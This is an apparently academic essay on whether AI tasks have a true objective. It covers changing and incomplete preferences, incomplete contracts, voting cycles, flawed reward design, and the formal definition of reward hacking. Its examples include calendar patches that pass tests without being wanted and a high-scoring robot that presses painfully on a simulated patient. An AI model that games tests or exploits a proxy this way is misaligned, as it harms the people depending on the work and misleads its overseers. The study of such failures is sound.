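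The objection is correct, but it only partly weakens the argument made by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. They do not claim that norms will produce a complete ranking, and one of their norms is to leave the decision to the person when the others don't settle it. This works if someone is available and has time to decide. A self-driving car can't hand over every hard choice between comfort and progress, and Wang accepts that trying to do so would be dangerous.

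Wang suggests building an AI agent that can at least recognise hard choices. It would contain several reward models, each with a different acceptable weighting, and would form a preference only when all of them ranked the options the same way. With one model's weighting at 0.3 and another's at 0.7, the agent would prefer plan A to plan C, but would report that it could not choose between A and B. Wang presents this as a concept and has not tested it.

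Spizzirri sees three options for an agent that still has to act. It can use some weighting after all, pick arbitrarily, or ask a human. Spizzirri thinks an agent that picks arbitrarily can no longer claim to be aligned, but this seems too strict. Wang considers a coin toss entirely appropriate for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but inappropriate for Sartre's student. If the maintainers would be content with either plan A or plan B, an agent that tosses a coin has not failed them.

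The argument from incompleteness therefore applies only when a task has several aims, there is no agreed way to trade them off, and the options are fairly well matched. It doesn't apply to the choice between a patch that works and one that crashes.

### Preferences that change

Suppose someone chooses Lisbon over Barcelona. Wang lists three possible explanations. The person may have preferred Lisbon all along, may have found the cities incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or may have had no preference at first and formed one by thinking it over. In the last case, the choice reveals a preference that did not exist when the person began to choose.

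Many psychologists think people often *construct* preferences in this way, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build on their work. In their account, a person evaluates the options separately under concepts such as beauty, honesty or health, then decides by weighing these evaluations against each other, as far as possible, in a way that suits the occasion. The same person may weigh them differently next time. A maintainer who has just spent a weekend tracing a fault through unreadable code will probably give clarity more weight than one who has just read complaints about slow software.

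If preferences change, a system meant to satisfy them needs a way to determine which ones count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by giving a person a different reward function, R_θ, for each state of mind θ. The state θ includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and an AI system's actions can change it.

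In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, he rates this at −100 and wants the system never to do it, even if he becomes a believer. If the system does it anyway, he becomes a believer, rates it at +100 and wants it to continue. In another example, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. While she is tired, she rates nudges at −100. Once a nudge gets her moving, she rates them at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The two cases have the same numbers and the same transitions between states of mind.

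Any rule based only on the numbers must therefore treat Bob and Diana alike. The table shows the results of four such rules when the system plans at least three steps ahead.

| Whose ratings count | What the system does to Bob | What the system does to Diana |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Shows him conspiracy theories | Nudges her |
| The person's at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories | Nudges her |
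| The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Those of every possible state of mind, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

Under the rule in the first row, showing Bob conspiracy theories three times scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than leaving him alone would score. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but none of the four rules produces both results. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller description might separate the cases, for instance by recording that Bob's change of mind involved misinformation. But someone would have to decide which differences matter, because the ratings don't show that.

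Relying on the person's initial ratings also has problems. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a young man, Derek, wants above all to become a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but will hate being one. A system that maximises his original reward function will push him into poetry and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, and each either rewards the system for influencing people in ways that seem wrong or is so cautious that the system can often do nothing.

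### Why sceptics still speak of a true reward function

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has a "true reward function", which in this setting means one correct way to combine the judgements of all the person's past, present and possible selves. Their main reason is that none of the eight rules they examined is clearly correct, and they cite several philosophers who reached similar conclusions. This supports their doubt but doesn't prove it, since a rule they didn't examine might do better.

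They then assume for the sake of argument that a true reward function exists, calling it "a useful abstraction". They do this to show that people who believe in it face the same practical problem. To recover it, a system would need either a perfect account of how moods, biases and changes of mind distort what people say, which behaviour alone can't supply, or feedback given in an ideal state of mind, free of those distortions. Carroll and colleagues think neither is achievable, so designers will have to work with reward functions that at least appear to change, whether or not there is a single true one behind them.

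The abstraction is also mathematically harmless. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has decided how to combine the judgements of a person's different selves, the problem can be rewritten with a single, unchanging reward that depends on the whole history. As with Bowling and colleagues' history-based reward, the formula requires the answer as an input, which here is the decision about how to combine those judgements.

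### What a person would want on reflection

Someone who believes in a true objective can answer that it is what the person would want after careful reflection and with all the relevant information, which excludes passing moods. This answer works well in many ordinary cases. Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and some weeks later asks it to order a burger. On reflection, she would probably side with her earlier request if she is merely hungry, but she would side with the later one if she has learned that her doctor misread her test results.

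Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution. It works when preferences change because people learn something about the world or about what they enjoy, but not when their values change. Someone who takes up an art form may come to value things that used to mean nothing to them, and someone else may lose interest in an old ambition without discovering any mistake in it. Neither has learned anything that makes their later preferences more correct.

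Another objection is that the standard of reflection depends on value judgements that preferences don't supply. Economists and philosophers have proposed correcting preferences by, for example, ignoring choices that people make under the influence of addiction, or asking what they would choose with full information. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that preferences don't determine what counts as full information or which circumstances to ignore. A person's corrected preferences therefore depend partly on the values of whoever designed the correction.

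Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can reach the ideal state of mind. Roderick Firth, a philosopher they cite, thought that an ideal observer would have to be omniscient. Their objection is a good reason to doubt that a system could recover an ideal preference, but a weak reason to doubt that the preference exists. There may be a definite answer to what the maintainers would have wanted if they had read every bug report, even though they never will.

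The reply requires that reflection lead to only one answer. The maintainers have never considered what should follow 28 February in a monthly series that began on 31 January. If they started by reading letters from people who write billing software, they might come to think of the series as belonging to the end of the month and settle on 31 March. If they started with letters from people who wanted a simple calculator, they might come to value predictability and settle on 28 March. In both cases they would have read all the letters and thought carefully. The reply would succeed if every sensible way of reflecting led to the same answer. Otherwise, "what they would want on reflection" refers to more than one ranking.

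Reflection would probably lead the maintainers to the same answer on most of the calendar repair, since it is hard to imagine any reasoning that would make them want a date for 45 January. The argument from changing preferences is stronger when a task lasts long enough for people to change, and especially when the system helps to change them, as tutors, therapy chatbots and recommender systems do. It has little force for a ten-minute task that leaves the person mostly unchanged.

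### Contracts with gaps

People constantly give each other tasks without settling every detail, and economists and lawyers have studied how they manage. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to a contract between the person who sets a task and the agent who carries it out.

A *complete contingent contract* is an ideal contract that specifies what the agent receives for every possible action in every possible situation. If the parties could write and enforce one, the agent would always have a reason to do what the other party wanted.

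In practice, nobody can write a complete contract. The parties can't foresee every situation, and it would cost too much to write down even those they can foresee. Some terms would be useless because no court could check whether the agent had kept to them. Sometimes the parties also leave a gap on purpose. They may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, or they may prefer to let a judge or arbitrator settle any dispute.

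A farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop, or if the peas arrive on time but rotten. Read literally, it requires the farmer to deliver in the first case and the buyer to pay in the second.

When a stated objective leaves a gap, someone fills it, usually by appeal to law or custom. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room. A vase now stands in the way, and the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker walks around it, because everyone understands that the job includes not breaking things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. They conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and conjecture that AI systems will need some way of consulting the norms of the society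 around them.

On its own, this theory does not show that tasks lack a true objective. The buyer already wanted fresh peas and would have said so at once if asked, but the contract left this out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves refer to a human's true utility function, which the stated reward fails to match.

Gaps that people leave on purpose support the case better. Suppose the maintainers tell an AI agent to "handle month ends sensibly" and intend to decide about 31 March once they see what users complain about. No evidence about the maintainers will reveal their decision, because they haven't made it yet. They may still have well-founded wishes about who should decide and when, and the agent could respect those by making the behaviour easy to change.

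A defender of the true objective may reply that the gap contains whatever the parties would have agreed on if they had discussed it. People think about the rotten peas in roughly this way, and there the answer is clear. For 31 March, the answer would depend on which maintainers joined the imagined discussion and what they knew at the time, so the reply has the same problem as the appeal to reflection.

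Custom does not always give one answer either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask what the worker should do if the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need and there is no time to go around the vase. Breaking the vase then seems right. But suppose the vase is sacred, and the patients believe breaking it would anger the gods and make them less likely to recover. The worker now has to know what the norms are and whose norms apply.

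In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) apply the comparison with contracts to language models. They suggest treating the gaps in a model's objective as an opportunity for the people the model affects to help shape that objective. This proposal makes most sense if some of the gaps have no correct answer yet, because otherwise participation would only be a way of finding the answer.

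### Three maintainers and no majority

A group can leave a question open even if every member has made up their mind. Suppose three maintainers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, are discussing which date the library should return after 28 February in the monthly series that began on 31 January. The options are 28 March, 31 March, or an error that requires the programmer to choose.

Ana wants simple behaviour, so she prefers 28 March, then 31 March. She puts the error last because it would interrupt programs that now run. Ben writes billing software and prefers 31 March, then the error. He puts 28 March last because it would silently produce wrong bills. Chloe thinks software should not guess, so she prefers the error, then 28 March. She puts 31 March last because it depends on how the series began.

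If they vote on one pair at a time, 28 March beats 31 March with the votes of Ana and Chloe, 31 March beats the error with the votes of Ana and Ben, and the error beats 28 March with the votes of Ben and Chloe. This cycle in the majority's preferences is known as *Condorcet's paradox*. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. For example, the error wins if the first vote is between 28 March and 31 March, but 28 March wins if the first vote is between 31 March and the error.

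Each maintainer has a complete and consistent ranking, so better information about what they want would not help. Pooling their comparisons may not help either. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the standard way of training a chatbot on comparisons from many people amounts to a *Borda count*, in which each person's ranking gives an option points according to its place. With two points for first place and one for second, all three options tie at three points.

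The usual reply is that votes leave out how strongly people feel. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi as the main technical argument for combining preferences in AI alignment. It applies when each person's preferences and the group's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the members share the same beliefs, and the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. Under these conditions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Suppose the maintainers' utilities are as follows.

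| | 28 March | 31 March | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Chloe | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Equal weights | 15 | 18 | 13 |
| Double weight for Chloe | 20 | 18 | 23 |

With equal weights, 31 March wins and the circle disappears. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, because people who didn't know which member of the group they would turn out to be should give each an equal chance. Equal weights mean something only if the three scales are comparable, and the axioms don't ensure that they are. Doubling all of Chloe's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged but makes the error win. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly conclude from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on social choice that a society needs collective judgements about which values to pursue and can't derive them from individual preferences alone.

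Many groups avoid the problem by giving someone the final say. If the project's rules let Ana decide how dates behave, her ranking decides the matter and the circle is irrelevant. When a customer or employer sets a task alone, that person already has the final say. The argument from disagreement applies to tasks that several people set together without agreeing how to settle their differences. It applies even more clearly to an AI system that is supposed to serve a whole society.

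### An experiment on evolving intent

If people often leave their tasks open, one might expect to see this in studies of vague requests. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could work out what a user wanted by talking to them. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden.)

Each test began with an exact specification, such as a particular toy excavator with electric wheels. A language model playing the user was given the specification but opened with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy", and revealed more in response to the assistant's questions. The assistant could ask questions for up to 15 turns and decided when to stop and begin the task. After each turn, the researchers had the assistant rank 15 candidate specifications, one of which was correct.

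The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at its lowest reasoning setting. After the vaguest openings, the models on average ranked the correct specification first in 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of computing tasks. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time. The GPT-5.4 models usually stopped asking questions after one or two turns.

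In a smaller test with five products and more specific opening requests, people identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. When the models guessed from the conversations people had conducted, the median model's score rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The people's advantage was therefore in asking questions, not in drawing conclusions from the answers.

This is good evidence that the models stopped too soon and asked poor questions, but it doesn't show that users have a complete specification in mind, because the researchers supplied one. In their design, the specification stays fixed and only the way the user expresses it changes. A real parent who says "I need something to keep him busy" may have no particular toy in mind and might be delighted with a wooden train set, but proposing one would count as wrong under the study's scoring.

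Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user can't capture everything real users do, including being genuinely unsure about the task, changing their preferences and contradicting themselves. They compared the simulated users with real ones and found that assistants performed about equally well with both. But the real users were describing tasks they had already completed, so they knew what they wanted. The researchers couldn't make the same check for the vaguest requests, where a user is most likely to have nothing definite in mind.

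### Games with fixed rules

Games with fixed rules are the clearest exception to all these arguments. Carroll and colleagues contrast people's changing wants with the score in a game, which an ordinary reward function can treat as objective. Winning at chess is a single aim, so no weights are needed. The rules define a win before the game begins, and a player's mood does not affect whether a position is checkmate. A reward of 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss fully expresses ordinary tournament scoring.

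Some less formal tasks come close to having a single objective. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can be adequate for buying groceries, planning a journey or solving maths homework, because people doing these things are usually willing to trade one quality against another. Spizzirri grants that a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool with a limited job and someone to supervise it. Such tasks may still involve conflicting values, as when a shopper wants organic vegetables but also a low price. A single score works when people are prepared to decide how much of one value they will give up for another on that occasion, and to accept the result.

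The calendar repair falls in between. Any acceptable patch must stop the crash and return an error for 45 January, and no plausible weighting, change of mind or vote among the maintainers would alter that. Someone who doubts that the task has a single true objective can therefore still agree that most patches are wrong. But the choice between plans A and B may have no right answer, and the choice between 28 and 31 March may have none until somebody makes it.

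Even in chess, the objective depends on what the person asked for. A parent who tells a chess program to give their daughter a good game wants her to enjoy herself and also to learn, but may have no view on how much of one to give up for the other. The parent may never have thought about how often she should win. What she enjoys will also change as she improves, partly because of the games she plays against the program.

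## The case for treating both the signal and the criterion as partial

The maintainers of the calendar library may not know whether 28 or 31 March is right, but they know that a patch is wrong if it returns a date for 45 January. If such a patch passes the tests, this one verdict shows that the tests are incomplete, even without a complete ranking of patches. The weaker rule is that nobody should assume the optimised signal or the judging criterion covers the whole intended problem. It relies only on verdicts like this, so people can follow it whether or not they believe in a true objective.

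### Harm that every acceptable weighting recognises

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives this point a mathematical form, using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. The model describes the state of the world by several features, such as happiness and beauty. Resources are limited, and a higher level of any feature uses more of them. A proxy counts only some of the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, reducing it slightly would free resources for a feature that the proxy counts, which would raise the proxy further.

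In one of Neth's examples, x units of happiness and y units of beauty cost 2ˣ + 2ʸ, and the budget is 20. The world starts with 3 units of each, which cost 16. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If both features matter equally, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25.

Now suppose that people have not settled how much each feature matters and would accept any weight on happiness from 0.3 to 0.7. The starting point has a weighted average of 3 whatever the weight. The end point has a weighted average of 4.25 times the weight on happiness, which is at most 2.98. Maximising the proxy therefore made things worse under every acceptable weighting, even though no single weighting is the true one.

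Neth proves a general version of this. If a proxy leaves out a feature that starts above its minimum, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point, then maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they began. The proof requires an ordering of states from better to worse, but the ordering can leave some pairs of states unranked.

The result applies to proxies pushed to the limit, and it doesn't establish how soon the harm begins. Also, not every omission is harmful. If the world starts with 2 units of each feature and both matter equally, the same proxy raises the total from 4 to 4.25.

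### A hundred patches

Suppose an AI system writes 100 patches for the calendar library. Its developers trained it on the visible tests, and an evaluator judges it by the hidden ones. The maintainers then read every patch.

| Number of patches | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Maintainers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Pass | Pass | Wanted |
| 27 | Pass | Pass | Not wanted |
| 5 | Pass | Fail | Not wanted |
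| 40 | Fail | Fail | Not wanted |

Of 100 patches, 60 pass the visible tests, and 55 of those also pass the hidden tests. The 40 that fail the visible tests also fail the hidden ones. An evaluator could truthfully report that the hidden tests confirmed the visible ones 95% of the time, but the maintainers want only 28 of the 55 patches that pass both, or 51%.

This could easily happen if one programmer wrote both sets of tests from the same bug report. The report doesn't mention 45 January, so the programmer didn't think of it either time. Hiding some of the tests prevents the system from tailoring its patches to them, but it doesn't add the cases the programmer forgot. Much of the agreement also comes from the 40 patches that fail both sets. These may still crash on 31 January, which almost any test of this repair would detect.

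A better criterion might agree with the signal less often. Suppose a different programmer writes hidden tests that detect 16 of the 32 unwanted patches that pass the visible tests, instead of 5. The two sets of tests now agree on only 84 patches, but the maintainers want 28 of the 44 that pass both, or 64%. High agreement can mean that the signal is good or that the criterion has the same gaps as the signal, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

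The 27 unwanted patches are among the 55 that pass both sets of tests, so the maintainers would not find them by investigating the five patches on which the tests disagree. The hidden tests have already rejected all five. If the maintainers read ten of the 55 at random, they would have less than a one in 2,000 chance of finding nothing wrong.

### Rewards for driving

The numbers in the patch example are invented, but studies of real reward functions have found large omissions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on teaching cars to drive with reinforcement learning. They examined ten of these closely, usually with help from the people who wrote them. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for a trip that ends in a crash halfway and for a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward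 functions gave the crash the higher total.

Knox and colleagues also calculated how much risk each reward function allowed. They looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash),

where G is the total reward. If a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 50, then p is 5/6. A car that crashes on one trip in seven would therefore do better to drive than to stay parked. None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, according to the researchers' rough estimates. Even the strictest would have approved of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.)

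Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping, which here meant extra rewards for habits that usually go with good driving, such as steering straight or staying near the centre of the lane. These habits are sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. All eight research teams that described how they arrived at their rewards had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until they were satisfied with the car's behaviour.

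The criteria for judging self-driving cars are also incomplete. California requires companies to report how far their cars travel per "disengagement", which is when the automatic system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that this measure covers only distance and one kind of unwanted event. It leaves out passengers' comfort and the difficulty of the route. A nervous safety driver who often takes over may also prevent collisions, so the car can look worse by distance per disengagement but better by distance per collision.

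### What trial and error produces

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found the same habit outside driving research. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

To study the consequences, they used a small grid world in which an agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. The agent can eat only where the food is, and only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty at random and has to go to another corner to drink. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

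Thirty people with experience of reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, had an hour to design a reward and choose a learning algorithm for an agent that had to avoid hunger in a grid with food and water in its corners. In 53% of cases, the final reward failed to express the task: in at least one layout of the grid, the best policy for earning reward was not the best policy for avoiding hunger. 83% of the rewards were correct when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% were correct when they were in opposite corners. This fits the view of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that a written reward is evidence about what its designer wants in familiar situations, and may be a poor guide elsewhere.

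Most participants scored each state by how good it seemed in itself. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. A learning algorithm adds rewards up over time, so although the order looks plausible, the best policy under these numbers is to stay by the water and keep drinking, collecting 0.3 each time without ever eating.

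Watching the trained agents was not a reliable way to choose between rewards. Booth and colleagues checked 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easiest layouts. Fifteen had abandoned a reward that performed much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well the resulting agents avoided hunger. They then changed either the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how strongly the agent reacts to each new experience, and repeated the ranking. The correlations between the rankings were only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

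Booth and colleagues could count these mistakes because they had chosen the task and knew exactly how to score it. They acknowledge that such a score is often hard to specify. Their results show that experienced people can fail to express even a simple, fully defined objective. These results support the rule, but they do not establish whether less clearly defined tasks have a complete objective.

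### Language models as reward designers

Language models can now write reward functions, train agents on them and revise the rewards based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared several such methods on simulated robots. Many of these methods use the benchmark's score to decide which reward to keep, so anything missing from the score is likely to be missing from the reward too.

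On a benchmark for humanoid robots, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. Two of the researchers watched videos of the robots and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. They judged all nine unnatural. Some of the robots flailed wildly. The researchers then wrote policies by hand that made a robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much reward.

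The study had only two raters, both from the research team, so it is weak evidence about what people in general would think. The raters also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). Another robot in the study had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. That is harder to excuse than the humanoid's ungraceful movement, since one could argue that nobody asked the humanoid to move gracefully.

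### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

A designer can test a reward before training anything by checking whether it ranks outcomes as a person would. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this check into a number that they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts pairs tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

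Their driving example uses rewards of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, while most people would prefer the parked car. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. That looks fairly high even though the rankings differ on whether a one-in-ten chance of a crash is acceptable.

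Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, using the same hunger task as Booth and colleagues. Participants chose between pairs of reward functions on behalf of an expert whose ranking of 12 runs they could see. They chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% to 95% of the time with it. However, the researchers used the task's own score both to generate the expert's ranking and to decide which agents were better. The coefficient clearly helped people match the ranking they were given, but the experiment could not test whether that ranking captured what anyone wanted.

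In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers ranked the clips in 148 pairs of videos of a simulated lunar lander. Eleven other practitioners then tried to express those preferences by adjusting eight weights in a reward function. Six of them saw the coefficient after every change and five did not. Agents trained on the resulting rewards reached the landing pad in 63% of attempts for the group that saw the coefficient and 20% for the group that did not. The groups were small, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The work was still slow, averaging 44 changes to the weights with the coefficient and 50 without it.

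The researchers assumed that the eight features were enough to express the task. If they weren't, adjusting the weights could not have supplied what was missing. The same paper also trains reward models to increase a smooth version of the coefficient directly. On three tasks, these models did at least as well as models trained with the standard method. But once training optimises the coefficient, it is no longer an independent check.

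### Whether a training signal has to express the goal

These studies treat a reward as defective if maximising it would not accomplish the task. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects this standard in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. Turner criticises a plan in which designers capture what they want in a scoring rule, train an AI system with it, and get the system to care only about the score. The plan is safe only if the rule is so complete that even a very capable system could maximise it without doing harm. Turner calls this requirement "robust grading" and considers it unnecessary and probably harder than alignment itself.

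One of Turner's reasons is that a system that cares about its score for making diamonds doesn't care about diamonds. If some plan would get a high score without producing diamonds, the system has an incentive to look for it. Turner is 95% confident that such plans exist for any scoring rule that has to judge real-world tasks. The designers would then have to keep strengthening the rule against a system whose design gives it an incentive to exploit the rule.

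Another reason is that each reward changes the network slightly, strengthening the computations that led to the rewarded action. Training doesn't simply copy the scoring rule into the system as a goal. Turner compares the signal to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal. Turner argues that human values develop in a similar way. People come to care about their families and friends, not about maximising activity in their brains' reward circuits.

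If this is right, a signal can leave out much of the intended problem without being defective. Early in training, developers might reward a repair agent just for finding the faulty line of code. That reward reflects little of what the maintainers want, but it may still help produce an agent that does what they want.

A signal that rewards unwanted actions is still at fault. Giving a dog a treat when it lifts its paws helps it learn the trick, but rewarding it for stealing food from the table teaches it to steal. If rewards strengthen whatever computations produced an action, as the chisel comparison suggests, then rewarding a patch that hides every error will strengthen the tendency to hide errors. A mild real example comes from one of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, in which racing cars failed to take the best line round the track, partly because the reward encouraged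 them to stay in the middle.

The two positions are compatible. A signal can omit part of the intended problem if something else in training supplies that part, but it should not conflict with the problem. Knox and colleagues similarly recommend defining shaping rewards separately from the reward that measures success, so that designers can see what each is for.

Turner's argument does not excuse gaps in the criterion, because the criterion has a different purpose from the training signal. The signal shapes the model and can be discarded when training ends, but someone still needs the criterion to check whether the model does what was intended.

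### What proxies are good for

Tests and scores are still useful when they are incomplete. Neth acknowledges that proxies help because many values are too complicated to measure directly. Steps, for example, are easy to count, while health depends on many things. In the calendar example, the tests could reject 45 of the 100 patches in seconds. Of all the patches, 28% were wanted, compared with 51% of those that passed both sets of tests, so the tests made the maintainers' work much easier.

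Optimizing a proxy can even come close to the best result if people stop in time. In the example of happiness and beauty, the starting point uses only 16 of the 20 units in the budget, so happiness can rise from 3 to about 3.58 before beauty has to fall. That brings the total to 6.58, compared with a best possible total of 6.64. Past that level of happiness, each further gain lowers beauty by more than it raises happiness.

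Neth suggests using this pattern deliberately by pursuing a proxy while things are improving overall, stopping when they get worse, and then looking for a better proxy. People would have to notice when the full value is falling, but they wouldn't have to measure it. Noticing can be hard if the harm takes time to appear or might have another cause. Using several proxies at once helps only if they don't all omit the same thing.

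A fuller assessment of what matters may also be worth the effort. In Neth's example, maximising happiness alone gives a total about 2.4 lower than the best possible, so a more complete assessment is worth having if the resources it uses are worth less than that. By the same reasoning, a detailed review may be excessive for a patch to someone's private calendar but worthwhile for a patch to software that bills thousands of customers.

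### Applying the rule to a repair

The maintainers can begin by writing down the intended problem in ordinary language, before they see any results. The description should include questions they have not decided, such as whether the monthly series should use 28 or 31 March. Otherwise, whoever writes a test with 31 March as the expected answer will settle the question without anyone noticing.

They can then compare the description with the signal and the criterion.

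| Part of the intended problem | Visible tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| The library does not crash on 31 January | Covered | Covered |
| The answer is right in leap years | Omitted | Covered |
| 45 January produces an error | Omitted | Omitted |
| The next volunteer can read the code | Omitted | Omitted |
| The right date follows 28 February in the series | Undecided | Undecided |

In the third and fourth rows, agreement between the tests is worthless as evidence. The maintainers can enter 45 January themselves and ask a volunteer who wrote neither set of tests to read a random sample of the patches that pass both. They can also use a check from Knox and colleagues, which takes two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way, like the parked car and the crash, and tests whether the scores rank them that way too.

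The written description will also have gaps, because the maintainers can't list what they haven't thought of. They need to look for failures that nobody predicted, which may occur outside the cases that look hardest. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a method that proposes new driving situations to help a designer find faults in a reward. In tests with a simulated designer whose true reward had been specified, the method led to better rewards than choosing situations at random or by how difficult they seemed. In one of the useful situations, the automated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. This is a reason to test the calendar library on ordinary dates such as 15 May as well as on 29 February.

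## Whether "reward hacking" has a meaning without a true objective

If an agent's calendar patch catches every error, and so returns a date for 45 January, it looks like reward hacking, because the patch scores well on the optimised signal without solving the intended problem. Someone who believes in a true objective can object that a sceptic has no right to call it that, since a signal can only miss an objective that exists. If the maintainers have no single objective, the agent has satisfied the only definite objective anyone gave it. The objection has some force, because formal definitions of reward hacking usually compare the signal with a true reward.

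### When two reward functions disagree

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. They call two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, *hackable* in a given environment and set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If R₁ is the proxy and R₂ is the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy's expected return and lowers the true one. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy's expected return never lowers the true one.

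One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks one clean room above two. It is unhackable as long as the robot either definitely cleans a room or definitely doesn't.

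That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while another cleans only the attic, 60% of the time. Switching from the first to the second raises the proxy's return from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers the owner's from 1.5 to 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return.

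The result follows from the way returns add up. A policy's *visit count* for a state and an action, F(s,a), is the average number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less if there is a discount. The expected return is each reward multiplied by its visit count, all added together:

J_R(π) = Σ R(s,a) F(s,a).

Suppose that at each of 12 steps an agent can speed up a piece of code, tidy one or do nothing. We can plot each policy as a point, with its average number of speed-ups on the horizontal axis and its average number of tidyings on the vertical axis. If the true reward is 0.5 for each speed-up or tidying, policies with equal returns lie on a straight line, and all such lines are parallel. A proxy that gives 0.6 for a speed-up and 0.4 for a tidying also has parallel lines, but they are somewhat steeper.

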